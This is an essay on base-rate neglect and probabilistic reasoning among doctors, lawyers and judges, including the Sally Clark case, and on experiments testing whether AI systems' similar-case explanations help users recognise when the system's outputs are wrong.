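A doctor also needs to know how strongly the evidence supports a diagnosis. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School's teaching hospitals how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%.

If the test catches every real case, testing 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the chance that a positive result is a real case is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 got this right, while 27 gave the most common answer, 95%. Manrai and colleagues repeated the question with 61 people at a Boston-area hospital in 2014. Fourteen were right, and 27 answered 95%.

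David Eddy's mammography problem, from *Probabilistic Reasoning in Clinical Medicine* (1982), is better known. In the adapted version that *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives, 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram (the test's sensitivity), and a woman without cancer has a 9.6% chance. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer:

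P(cancer | positive) = P(positive | cancer) × P(cancer) / [ P(positive | cancer) × P(cancer) + P(positive | no cancer) × P(no cancer) ]

The vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction is the share of all women who have cancer and test positive, and the bottom is the share of all women who test positive. With Eddy's figures:

(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

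According to *Explaining computation of predictive values*, 95 out of 100 physicians put the figure between 70% and 80%.

The mammogram is quite good evidence. Its likelihood ratio is about 8.3 (80% divided by 9.6%), so a positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 8.3. But the odds start at 1 to 99, so they rise only to about 1 to 12. The 1% is the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in the relevant population before anyone examines the particular case. Giving it too little weight is called base-rate neglect.

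Doctors may do better at work than on these written puzzles. Norman thinks experienced clinicians probably have better intuitions about base rates than novices do. A doctor who has followed up many women with positive mammograms has seen far more false alarms than cancers, and she may have learned this without calculating it. Her memory is selective, as the experiments with look-alike cases indicate, but the mix of patients she has seen reflects how common the disease is among them. This makes step 1 fairly safe for common conditions in a doctor's own practice. It is much less safe when she has to interpret figures for a new test or AI system, because she has no experience with it to correct her arithmetic.

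### Judging by resemblance

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered an influential explanation of base-rate neglect, arguing that people often judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member. They called this habit the representativeness heuristic. Resemblance doesn't depend on how common the class is, so people who judge this way leave the base rate out.

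In an experiment from *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), participants read short descriptions of people and estimated the probability that each was an engineer. One group believed the descriptions came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other group believed the reverse. The groups' average estimates were 55% and 50%, respectively. By Bayes' theorem, a description that justifies an estimate of 50% when there are 30 engineers justifies about 84% when there are 70. Participants used the base rates correctly when they had no description, but ignored them when a description fitted both professions equally well, typically estimating 50% in both groups.

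Eddy's physicians may instead have confused the probability of disease given a positive test with the test's sensitivity, which is the probability of a positive test given disease. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* notes that doctors and medical students often make this mistake. It would explain answers between 70% and 80% for a test with a sensitivity of 80%. A positive result doesn't obviously resemble a typical cancer patient, so the mammography problem doesn't clearly test the representativeness heuristic.

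Kahneman and Tversky's account fits case-based explanations much better. These explanations show the reader how a case resembles earlier ones, and people tend to give resemblance too much weight. They usually omit how common the outcome is where the reader works, which people tend to neglect.

### Seven malignant cases out of ten

Suppose an AI system shows doctors at a clinic the ten stored lesions most similar to a new one, and seven of them are malignant. The chance that the new lesion is malignant is still far below 70%. Half of the lesions in the archive are malignant, because the developers wanted plenty of cancers for the system to learn from, but only 1% of the lesions at the clinic are.

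Suppose the archive contains 1,000 malignant and 1,000 benign lesions, and that 70 of the malignant ones and 30 of the benign ones look like the new lesion. The clinic sees 10,000 lesions, and again 7% of the malignant ones and 3% of the benign ones look like the new lesion.

| | Archive | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Malignant lesions that look like the new one (7%) | 70 | 7 |
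| Benign lesions | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Benign lesions that look like the new one (3%) | 30 | 297 |
| Share of look-alikes that are malignant | 70 of 100, or 70% | 7 of 304, or 2.3% |

The evidence is the same in both columns. A malignant lesion is 7/3 times as likely as a benign one to look like this, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.3. (It is a coincidence that the probability is also 2.3%.) In general,

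odds in the clinic = odds among the cases shown × (base-rate odds in the clinic / base-rate odds in the archive)

Here that is 7/3 × (1/99) / (1/1), or 7 to 297.

A reader can't tell from the ten cases alone how strong the evidence is, or even whether it counts for or against the diagnosis. Only the archive changes in the next table; the display stays at seven out of ten and the clinic's base rate at 1%.

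| Share of the archive that is malignant | Likelihood ratio of "7 of 10" | Probability of cancer in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 231 | 70% |
| 10% | 21 | 17.5% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 2.3% |
| 70% | 1 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.3% |

The reader can treat the share of malignant neighbours as the probability of cancer only in the top row, where the archive has the same base rate as the clinic. In the bottom row, seven malignant neighbours out of ten are evidence against cancer, because ten lesions picked at random from that archive would include nine malignant ones on average.

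The correction assumes that malignant lesions at the clinic are as likely to resemble the new one as malignant lesions in the archive are, and that the same holds for benign lesions. This often won't be quite true. If the archive's benign lesions all came from biopsies, they looked suspicious enough to test, and the clinic's ordinary benign lesions would resemble a cancer less often, so the true probability would be higher than 2.3%. If screening at the clinic finds cancers earlier, when they are less conspicuous, the true probability could be lower. A difference in equipment, like the one that may have hurt the mammography model at Emory, could shift it in either direction.

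Ten cases are also a very small sample. If they were drawn at random from similar lesions in the archive, the 95% Wilson interval for the malignant share is about 40% to 89%, which corresponds to 0.7% to 7.7% at the clinic. That range includes the 2% threshold for a biopsy. With six malignant neighbours instead of seven, the estimate would be 1.5%, and the patient could avoid the biopsy. A reader who compared 60% with 70% would think the difference hardly mattered, since both are far above 2%.

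### Showing the base rate separately

An explanation could show the base rate and the evidence from the cases as two separate figures. In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019), Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues list this among five requirements for explanations of AI outputs. They object that many existing explanations report only the final probability, which combines the two.

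They measure evidence by its weight, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so Bayes' theorem becomes a sum:

log odds after the evidence = log odds from the base rate + weight of evidence

For the clinic above, using natural logarithms, the base rate contributes log(1/99), or −4.60, and the seven malignant neighbours contribute log(7/3), or +0.85. The total, −3.75, corresponds to a 2.3% probability of cancer. A doctor who saw −4.60 next to +0.85 would at least notice that the cases count for much less than the rarity of cancer. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest showing only pieces of evidence whose weight is at least 2 in either direction. By that rule, again with natural logarithms, seven malignant neighbours out of ten would be too weak to display.

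Their method can also divide the evidence into parts. They tried it on a simple classifier that used breast cell measurements from the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data and predicted that one sample was malignant. The base rate, cell radius and cell area counted slightly against this prediction, but the cells' concavity and compactness counted strongly in favour and outweighed the rest. A pathologist could disagree with any one of these items without rejecting the whole result.

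But the base rate in that example counted only slightly against cancer because it comes from the data set, in which about 37% of the samples are malignant. If 1% of a clinic's samples were malignant, the base rate would count heavily against cancer, and the odds of cancer would be about 59 times lower. Separating the two figures lets a deployer replace the data set's base rate with its own, though someone still has to make that change. It would be difficult if the system showed only a final probability. Barnett and colleagues' mammography model needs the same adjustment, since its estimates of cancer partly reflect the share of malignant masses in its training images.

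Eddy's problem states the base rate separately, in its first sentence, yet nearly all the physicians gave answers about ten times too high. Showing the base rate is therefore not enough if readers have to combine it with the evidence themselves. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues did not test their explanations on users and say that such tests are needed. They also point out that, for an opaque model, a separate program has to estimate the weights, so these could be wrong too.

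### Counting cases at the right base rate

In reply to the pessimistic studies, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued that doctors reason badly about probabilities partly because of how researchers present them. They proposed natural frequencies, which *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* defines as frequency counts that preserve base rates. In this version of Eddy's problem, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer. Of those 10, 8 test positive, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The task is to work out how many of the women who test positive have cancer.

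The answer is 8 out of 8 + 95, or 8 of 103. This calculation is shorter than Bayes' theorem because the counts already include the base rate. The 95 is large because so many women don't have cancer, so a reader takes the base rate into account without having to think about it. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that clinicians in Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's research got 10% of such problems right when they received probabilities. With natural frequencies, the physicians in their 1998 study got 46% right.

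The "7 of 10" in a case-based explanation is a count of cases, but it is not a natural frequency, because the developers decided how many malignant and benign lesions went into the archive. It therefore lacks the base rate that makes natural frequencies helpful for reasoning. A doctor who has learned to trust counts more than percentages might be more inclined to believe it.

Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, recommend using counts to explain rules that a program has learned from data. Readers would see that 100 films matched a rule's conditions and that 80 of them had good ratings, instead of "confidence = 80%, support = 10%". This is a sensible way to keep readers from overlooking the sample size, but it would correct base-rate neglect only if the 100 films came from a collection like the one the reader is choosing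 from. Kliegr and colleagues add that researchers still need to test how such biases affect people who use machine-learning models.

Natural frequencies help people solve medical probability problems, but most still get the answer wrong. In a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, 76% of participants, some of them medical professionals, failed to calculate the probability of disease after a positive test even with natural frequencies. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 167 medical students and 162 psychology students the same problem in two forms. One form used natural frequencies, and the other used odds and a likelihood ratio, so that a positive result multiplied odds of 10 to 990 by eight. Both forms also asked about a person who tests positive twice.

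| | Natural frequencies | Odds and likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Right after one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Right after two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Students did better with natural frequencies than with odds when the question involved one test, but worse when it involved two. With odds, the student accounts for a second positive result by multiplying by eight again, which gives 640 to 990. With natural frequencies, the student has to turn the counts back into rates and apply them to the 8 true and 95 false positives. Of the 119 students who got the one-test question right with natural frequencies, only 12 got the two-test question right.

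A clinic faces a similar choice between natural frequencies and likelihood ratios. Natural frequencies hold only for the population they come from, so a doctor would need new counts for a patient whose family history of cancer raises the base rate. The same likelihood ratio applies to patients with and without that history, provided the evidence is equally strong for both. However, students rated natural frequencies as much easier to follow. Multiplying likelihood ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. An AI system's output and the similar cases it displays usually come from the same data, so a doctor who multiplied their likelihood ratios would count much of the evidence twice.

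The simplest way to get a count at the right base rate is to draw the similar cases from the clinic's own consecutive patients. But for a rare disease, ten cases are too few to be informative. If 2.3% of such lesions are malignant, all ten similar cases will be benign about 79% of the time, and the display will look the same as it would for a lesion with a 0.1% risk. On the figures above, the clinic would need records of about 10,000 lesions to find seven malignant look-alikes.

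Most clinics would do better to keep the archive and adjust its counts to their own base rate. The radiologist could still compare the new lesion with a few real ones, and the screen would show that about 7 of every 304 such lesions at her clinic are malignant. She would not have to do the calculation that nearly two-thirds of the students got wrong even with natural frequencies.

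## Lawyers and judges who misjudge probabilities

In law, step 1 of the argument from expert practice covers two kinds of verdict. A lawyer who cites a binding precedent may be well justified in saying what the law requires. Her client usually also wants a forecast of whether he will win, which researchers can compare with the actual outcome.

### How well lawyers predict their own cases

In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers about one of their cases that they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named a minimum goal, such as an acquittal, and estimated the probability of achieving at least that. After the case ended, the researchers compared the result with the goal.

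The lawyers estimated their chances of success at 64% on average, and 57% succeeded. The errors were larger among the least and most confident lawyers. Those who put their chances at 45% or less were underconfident, estimating 27% on average when 48% succeeded. Estimates between 46% and 65% were about right. Lawyers who gave estimates above 65% were overconfident, and those who were 86–100% sure succeeded only 70% of the time, according to *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, from UCI News.

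A lawyer's confidence is therefore weak evidence about her case. Confidence of 86–100% has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, enough to raise a 57% chance to 70%.

Lawyers with more than ten years in practice gave estimates that matched their success rates no more closely than other lawyers' did. One reason may be that lawyers misremember their results. When interviewers asked afterwards, without reminding them of their original goal, 66% said they had achieved it. A lawyer who bases a forecast on her own past cases may therefore count some losses as wins.

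Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also asked some lawyers to think of reasons why they might fail before giving an estimate, but this made no difference to the average. The first reason lawyers gave concerned the facts of the case for 37.5% of them and the judge or jury for 24.8%. Only 8% began with a reason from the category that included precedent, the court and its location. A lawyer can cite the right precedent and still predict badly because the jury doesn't believe her witness.

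The study has some limits. The lawyers chose their own goals, and 378 of the original 859 dropped out, mostly because their trials were postponed. The study also can't separate poor judgement from loyalty to a client. In experiments in the 1990s, Loewenstein, Babcock and colleagues found that even students who argued a randomly assigned side of a dispute tended to overestimate the strength of that side.

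### Why reported cases are a poor sample

A lawyer who distrusts her own memory could count outcomes in the law reports, but these leave out most disputes, which never reach a judgment. Every case in the study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues was supposed to go to trial, but only 31% did, while 59% settled and 10% ended in some other way, such as dismissal.

The cases that go to trial are unusual. In 1984 the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein argued that the two sides tend to settle when they agree about who would win, because a trial would only add to their costs. They go to trial when they disagree, which happens most often when the case is close.

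Suppose, using invented figures, that in one type of dispute 2% of clear cases reach judgment, compared with 60% of close ones, and each side wins half of the close ones.

| | Disputes | Reach judgment | Plaintiff wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff clearly in the right | 700 | 14 | 14 |
| Defendant clearly in the right | 200 | 4 | 0 |
| Close | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 78 | 44 |

Plaintiffs win 56% of the judgments (44 of 78), but they would have won 75% if every dispute had gone to court. A lawyer who took the 56% figure from the reports might advise a client with a strong claim to settle for far too little. Law reports add further selection because they favour decisions that raise a new point of law.

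This is harder to correct than the excess of malignant lesions in the archive, because nobody knows who would have won the disputes that settled, and many settlements are confidential.

Cases reach judgment when the parties fail to settle. This selection doesn't weaken a precedent's authority, and a close case may be especially useful for showing where a legal boundary lies. But when a program retrieves ten similar judgments and reports that the plaintiff won seven, that frequency comes from a sample that leaves out settled disputes.

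### Judges and a falling barrel

Judges, unlike lawyers, have no client to be loyal to. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 US magistrate judges, who handle preliminary matters and many civil cases in federal courts.

In one problem, a barrel breaks loose at a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers there secure 1 barrel in 1,000 negligently. A negligently secured barrel has a 90% chance of breaking loose, and a safely secured one has a 1% chance. The judges had to say how likely it was that negligence caused the accident.

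Suppose workers at a warehouse negligently secure 100 out of 100,000 barrels, and 90 of those fall. Of the other 99,900, about 999 fall. So 90 of the 1,089 fallen barrels, or 8.3%, were negligently secured. When judges estimated the probability of negligence, about 41% chose the right range, 0–25%, but almost as many chose 76–100%. An American civil court normally finds for the plaintiff if negligence is more probable than not, so on these facts the judges who chose 76–100% would have held the warehouse liable for an accident that was probably not its fault.

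The judges did better than the doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals, where 11 of 60 solved a similar problem, but the judges only had to pick one of four ranges, which is easier than producing a figure. Guthrie and colleagues attribute this error to the representativeness heuristic. They found that judges were somewhat less prone than lay people to the error and to being swayed by how a choice is worded, but all five illusions they tested had a significant effect. The other three were hindsight bias, being influenced by an irrelevant starting number, and overrating oneself. For example, 56% of the judges placed themselves in the quarter of judges overturned least often on appeal.

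Later research gives little reason to think that this sample was exceptional. In *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), the same researchers gave 252 Florida trial judges three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. The judges solved 1.23 on average. That test didn't repeat the barrel problem, but it suggests that judges often rely on a first intuition. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews a wide range of experiments and field studies in which factors outside the law influenced judges.

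Judges answering a questionnaire lack much of the help they have in court, such as expert witnesses and lawyers who point out each other's mistakes. Sally Clark's trial had both, but a serious error about probability still reached the jury.

### One in 73 million

Clark was an English solicitor whose first son, Christopher, died suddenly in 1996 at 11 weeks. Her second son, Harry, died in 1998 at 8 weeks. The prosecution argued that she had killed both, and in November 1999 a jury convicted her of murder by a majority of 10 to 2. Most of the evidence was medical, and the doctors disagreed about it.

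One prosecution witness, the paediatrician Roy Meadow, also gave a statistic about cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS). This is the label for a baby's sudden death that remains unexplained after a full investigation. A large British study had estimated the rate in families where nobody smoked, someone earned a wage, and the mother was not under 27 with an earlier child. In such families, including the Clarks, it was 1 in 8,543. For two deaths, Meadow multiplied this figure by itself:

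1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000

He told the jury that, with about 700,000 births a year in Britain, this would happen by chance about once a century. He also compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National, a horse race, four years running.

The statistician Philip Dawid explained what was wrong in *Sally Clark Appeal*, a statement for her lawyers. The probability of two cot deaths in a family is

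P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given the first)

Squaring is correct only if the first death leaves the risk of a second unchanged. But siblings share genes and a home, so one SIDS death makes it more likely that the family has some unknown risk factor, and the next baby probably has it too. Squaring also magnifies any error in the original rate, so a rate three times too low makes the result nine times too low. Dawid thought an error of that size was quite possible, because few of the deaths in the study could have come from families like the Clarks.

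The philosopher Neven Sesardic defends the squaring in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (2007). He points out that parents who have lost one baby may take extra care of the next, which would lower the risk. He also quotes many specialists, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, who believed that cot deaths in a family were independent. So Meadow may have been relying on a respectable medical opinion instead of making an elementary mistake. But Meadow didn't tell the jury that his figure depended on independence, and the study he was quoting warned that other family factors might matter.

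Later evidence mostly suggests that sudden infant deaths in the same family are not independent. *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died*, which covers more than 2.6 million Danish births, found a higher rate among siblings. *Recurrent sudden unexpected death in infancy* (Garstang, Campbell and Cohen, 2020) studied British families who had already lost a baby and put the risk of another sudden unexpected death at ten times the general rate, as Medical Xpress (2020) reported. Part of that increase comes from smoking and unsafe sleeping, so the increase may have been smaller for a family like the Clarks.

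Even a tenfold increase in the probability gives 1 in 7.3 million, which still sounds damning. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* makes the same point with a 4.3-fold increase and concludes that ignoring the dependence can't have been the only mistake.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

The more important mistake was to read 1 in 73 million as the probability that the two deaths were accidental, as some newspapers did. At best, it was the probability that a family like the Clarks would lose two babies to SIDS. This error, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that she is innocent, given the evidence. Eddy's physicians may have made a similar mistake with the mammogram.

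Dawid shows that this reasoning is absurd by applying it to murder. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classified as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives a probability of about 1 in 2.2 billion of two babies in a family being murdered. If a tiny probability were enough to rule out cot death, this one would also rule out murder.

Two babies had died, so the jury needed to compare the possible explanations:

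odds of murder against SIDS = [P(two murders) / P(two SIDS deaths)] × [P(medical evidence, if murder) / P(medical evidence, if SIDS)]

Dawid illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose that 1 family in 5 million loses two babies to SIDS and 1 in 15 million loses two to murder. Among 150 million families, 30 would lose two babies to SIDS and 10 would lose two to murder, so before anyone looked at the medical evidence, the probability of murder in a family with two such deaths would be 10 in 40, or 25%. If the medical findings were five times as likely after murder as after SIDS, the odds would become 5 to 3 in favour of murder, a probability of 62.5%.

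The correct figures are disputed. Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, put the probability that the deaths were natural at more than two-thirds, but she left out the medical evidence. Sesardic objects that the jury had heard days of it. His own corrected calculation, based on the evidence known in 2000, gives a probability of murder above 99%, though he takes no position on whether Clark was guilty.

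His result depends heavily on a few uncertain inputs. The first row of the table uses his figures, which assume that 10% of recorded cot deaths are really murders. Each later row changes one more input.

| Risk of a second cot death | Chance that a parent who has killed one baby kills the next | How strongly the medical evidence favours murder | Probability of murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.069% (independent) | 10% | 5 times | 99% |
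| 0.69% (ten times higher) | 10% | 5 times | 93% |
| 0.69% | 0.78% | 5 times | 50% |
| 0.69% | 0.78% | not at all | 17% |

The 0.78% is an estimate by the mathematician Ray Hill, who campaigned for Clark's release. Sesardic thinks it is too low, partly because it comes from families who volunteered for a study. He may be right, but nobody has good data on how often an undetected killer kills again. The comparison has the right form, and it shows that population statistics could not settle the case either way. But it leaves out natural causes other than SIDS, although the pathologist had originally attributed Christopher's death to an infection.

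### How far the courts' checks worked

A defender of step 1 can reply that legal justification has always depended on more than one person's reasoning. Opposing counsel looks for contrary evidence and precedents, the judge gives reasons, and a higher court can reverse the result. A conclusion that survives this process has more support than the lawyer or judge could give it alone. This is a good reply to the experiments, because a judge who gets the barrel problem wrong on paper might get it right after hearing both sides.

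In the Clark case the checks detected the error early but were slow to correct its effects. The Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003) records that at the trial the defence cross-examined Meadow but didn't object to the statistic as evidence. Its expert Professor Berry, an editor of the study, called the squaring an illegitimate oversimplification. (Another of the study's authors, Peter Fleming, complained to The Lawyer that counsel's questions had kept a colleague from explaining its limits.) The judge warned the jury that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics", but nobody gave them the comparison with double murder.

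Outsiders noticed the mistake quickly. In January 2000, Watkins (2000) argued in the *British Medical Journal* paper *Conviction by mathematical error?* that it made the conviction unsafe. At the first appeal that October, the judges agreed that the figure didn't help to decide whether the deaths were natural, and called it "merely a distraction". But they upheld the conviction because they considered the rest of the evidence overwhelming.

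The Royal Statistical Society (2001) then objected in a public statement that the squaring had no empirical justification and that the jury needed the relative likelihood of the two explanations. In its *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), the society also criticised the appeal judges for relying on written submissions instead of examining the statistical experts, and for repeating the "once a century" claim without comment. That claim applied a rate for low-risk families to every birth in the country. The society could cite these faults by paragraph number because the court had published its reasons.

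A different kind of evidence freed Clark. Her husband and others kept working on the case, and hospital records turned up showing that laboratory tests had found bacteria in the fluid around Harry's brain and spine. The pathologist, Alan Williams, had known of the results but not disclosed them. An expert now thought Harry had probably died of an infection. In January 2003, more than three years after the trial, the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions. The court added that the statistic might have had a major effect on the jury, and that it would probably have allowed the appeal on that ground alone if counsel had argued it fully.

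Another problem with the reply is that these checks apply only in court, whereas most disputes settle on the basis of the lawyers' forecasts. If a lawyer tells her client that he has a 90% chance of winning, no opponent cross-examines her on that estimate and nobody can appeal against it. To judge her forecasts, a law firm has to look at how often her earlier ones came true.

An AI system that predicts a client will win and displays a precedent has copied the one part of legal practice that is easy to copy. The firm could add some of the checks, for example by asking a second lawyer to search the same case base for decisions that went the other way, but she would need access to all of it. Clark's defence had capable experts, but they could examine only the test results that the prosecution's pathologist had passed on. A lawyer who sees only the precedents a system selects to support its output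 is in a similar position.

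## Experiments on what similar cases do to the people who see them

A similar case could still help a doctor or lawyer who misjudges probabilities, provided it convinces her more often when the AI system is right than when it is wrong. Few experiments have measured this, and most of the participants were not experts. The results are mixed, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether the cases shown could ever cast doubt on the system.

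### Liking, being convinced and deciding better

An experiment can measure whether people like an explanation, whether it convinces them to accept the output, and whether it helps them make better decisions. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, similarly distinguishes plausibility (an explanation seems coherent and understandable) from utility (it helps people achieve their goals). The fairness ratings that Binns, Dodge and their colleagues collected show whether people liked the explanations, but not whether the explanations helped anyone make better decisions.

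An explanation can improve decisions without being informative. Suppose a doctor working alone is right for 80% of her patients, and an AI system is right for 90%. An explanation that persuaded her to always accept the system's output would raise her accuracy to 90% without helping her identify which outputs are wrong. The hospital could get the same result by persuading her to defer to the system without any explanation.

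Researchers therefore need to report separately how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. The likelihood ratio compares these two rates, so it equals 1 if an explanation makes people accept everything.

### Examples that made wrong advice more persuasive

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and needed to adjust their usual dose of insulin. A fictitious system gave them advice that was right two-thirds of the time. One group saw only the advice. Another group also saw a rule, for example that the system would have advised a normal dose if the temperature had been above 30 degrees. The third group saw two past situations, a similar one where the same advice had been correct and a contrasting one where different advice had been correct.

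Participants practised on 18 situations and learned after each one whether they had decided correctly, so they knew that the system made mistakes. They then faced 30 more situations without feedback. Both groups that saw explanations followed the system's advice more often than the group that saw none (p = 0.049 for rules and p < 0.001 for examples), but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions (p = 0.19). The group that saw examples made the most correct decisions, but with about 15 people per group this could easily be due to chance.

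Participants' ratings of their own ability to recognise bad advice also had no significant correlation with how many decisions they got right.

The examples may have been so persuasive because of how they were chosen. Whatever the system advised, the display included a past situation in which that advice had worked. A participant's only sign that the advice was wrong this time would have been a poor match between that situation and the current one.

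A larger and more recent experiment also found no clear benefit from examples. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 online participants decide whether to approve eight loan applications each. They compared six conditions:

- no AI
- the AI's prediction alone
- the prediction with similar past applications
- the prediction with a weight for each feature of the application
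- the prediction with a rule
- the prediction with counterfactuals, which are changes that would have reversed it

None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly at the researchers' strict threshold (p < 0.01). Feature weights and counterfactuals would have passed the usual threshold of 0.05, but similar applications would not have.

Eleven participants said the similar applications were easy to understand or quick to use, but another eleven comments were complaints that the applications lacked detail or were hard to trust. One participant found they made the decision easy but was "not sure about their reliability". Cau and Spano also describe an earlier experiment on stock trading, in which people accepted confident but wrong predictions more often when shown examples than when shown feature weights or rules.

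### The opposing case that people rate lower

A developer could make the display less one-sided by adding a similar case with the opposite outcome. In *Cases are King* (2023), Gates, Leake and Wilkerson tested what people think of this. (Leake also wrote the reply to Dodge.) The study's 89 participants, about 90% of whom had a background in science or engineering, saw predictions of whether people leaving a pub were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The explanation was the most similar past case, which appeared in one of four ways:

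- alone
- with a table of similarities and differences
- with the same comparison in words
- next to the most similar case with the opposite outcome

Participants rated each explanation on a five-point scale for how convincing it was, how well it helped them assess the system's decision-making, and whether they would trust the system in future. The opposing case lowered all three ratings, after Gates and colleagues adjusted for whether the prediction was right and how similar the supporting case was. It made explanations about 0.3 points less convincing than the supporting case alone. They had expected the opposing case to help, because it shows how far the supporting case applies.

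About half of the predictions were wrong, and participants didn't know which, so some loss of confidence was appropriate, although Gates and colleagues describe the effect as detrimental. A deployer needs to know whether the opposing case lowered confidence more when the prediction was wrong. The average ratings for each display don't show this, and participants never had to decide whether to accept a prediction. Gates and colleagues mention an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues in which opposing cases had little effect overall but were useful when participants thought a recommendation was incorrect.

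A developer who chose the display with the best ratings would remove the only case that counts against the system's answer. Users would probably like the result better, though it might well leave them less informed.

### Similar cases that reveal the system's mistakes

The most favourable result for case-based explanation comes from *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), a study of only 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Each participant decided 16 cases alone, then the same 16 again with an AI's predictions. For eight of these, they saw which features had influenced the prediction. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar people in the training data, along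 with what the AI had predicted for them and whether it had been right.

| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Participants with feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Participants with similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Persuasion can't explain the result in the last row, because participants who accepted every prediction would have been right only 62.5% of the time. Copying the true answer for the most similar person wouldn't have made them much more accurate. So the participants must have distinguished some of the right predictions from the wrong ones.

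The income task had only two possible answers, so one can work out how often participants accepted the AI's prediction. With similar cases, they accepted 59 of 65 right predictions and 24 of 39 wrong ones, which made them about 1.5 times as likely to accept a right prediction as a wrong one. With feature weights, they accepted 56 of 65 right predictions and 32 of 39 wrong ones, and this likelihood ratio was only 1.05.

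Chen and colleagues also counted how often the AI had been right about the two similar people. The next table combines both tasks.

| AI's predictions for the two similar people | Times the AI was right about the new person | Times the AI was wrong | Participants' correct decisions when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 93 | 33 | 9 of 33 |
| One right | 37 | 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 23 | 20 of 23 |

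Most of the benefit came from the 23 displays that showed the AI had been wrong about both similar people. In all of them, the AI was also wrong about the new person, and participants nearly always overruled it. When it had been right about both similar people, participants rarely noticed if it was wrong about the new one.

The display in this study gave participants a very short record of the AI's performance on similar people. A doctor, by contrast, usually cites an earlier patient because the case supports her diagnosis, and she would rarely add that she had misdiagnosed the last two patients who looked like this one. The display also avoids one of Dodge's objections, that users don't learn what happened the last time the system got such a case wrong.

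The same display may not work with another system. The similar people came from the AI's training data, and a model that has memorised its training data would appear to have been right about nearly everyone in it. To keep the warning useful, the developer would have to draw the similar cases from data the model wasn't trained on.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Only 13 people did each task, and the researchers deliberately included many wrong predictions. Nobody saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so some of the gain could have come from the predictions themselves or from considering each case a second time. Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory. They also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did less than feature-based explanations to help people rely on a model appropriately.

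### What radiologists' approval adds to a 90% accurate system

*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested examples on people with medical training. Seven radiology residents and one medical student looked at chest X-rays and an AI's judgement of whether each showed a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The AI was about 90% accurate, but the researchers chose the X-rays so that it was wrong about half of them.

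Each participant judged 16 X-rays. For eight, they saw a saliency map of the areas that had influenced the AI. For the other eight, they also saw four examples from the training data, each with its own saliency map. They then said whether they would certify the AI for similar images.

They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right (72%) and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong (39%). The likelihood ratio is 46/25, or about 1.8. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the odds that an output is right start at 9 to 1, and certification raises them:

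9 × 1.84 ≈ 16.6, or a probability of about 94%

The table applies the same rates to 1,000 outputs.

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs (900) | 647 | 253 |
| Wrong outputs (100) | 39 | 61 |
| Share that are right | 94% | 81% |

Certification would therefore raise the hospital's confidence in an output from 90% to 94%. The outputs that radiologists declined to certify would still be right 81% of the time, so a hospital that ignored them would discard about four right answers for every wrong one. It would do better to send those X-rays to a second radiologist.

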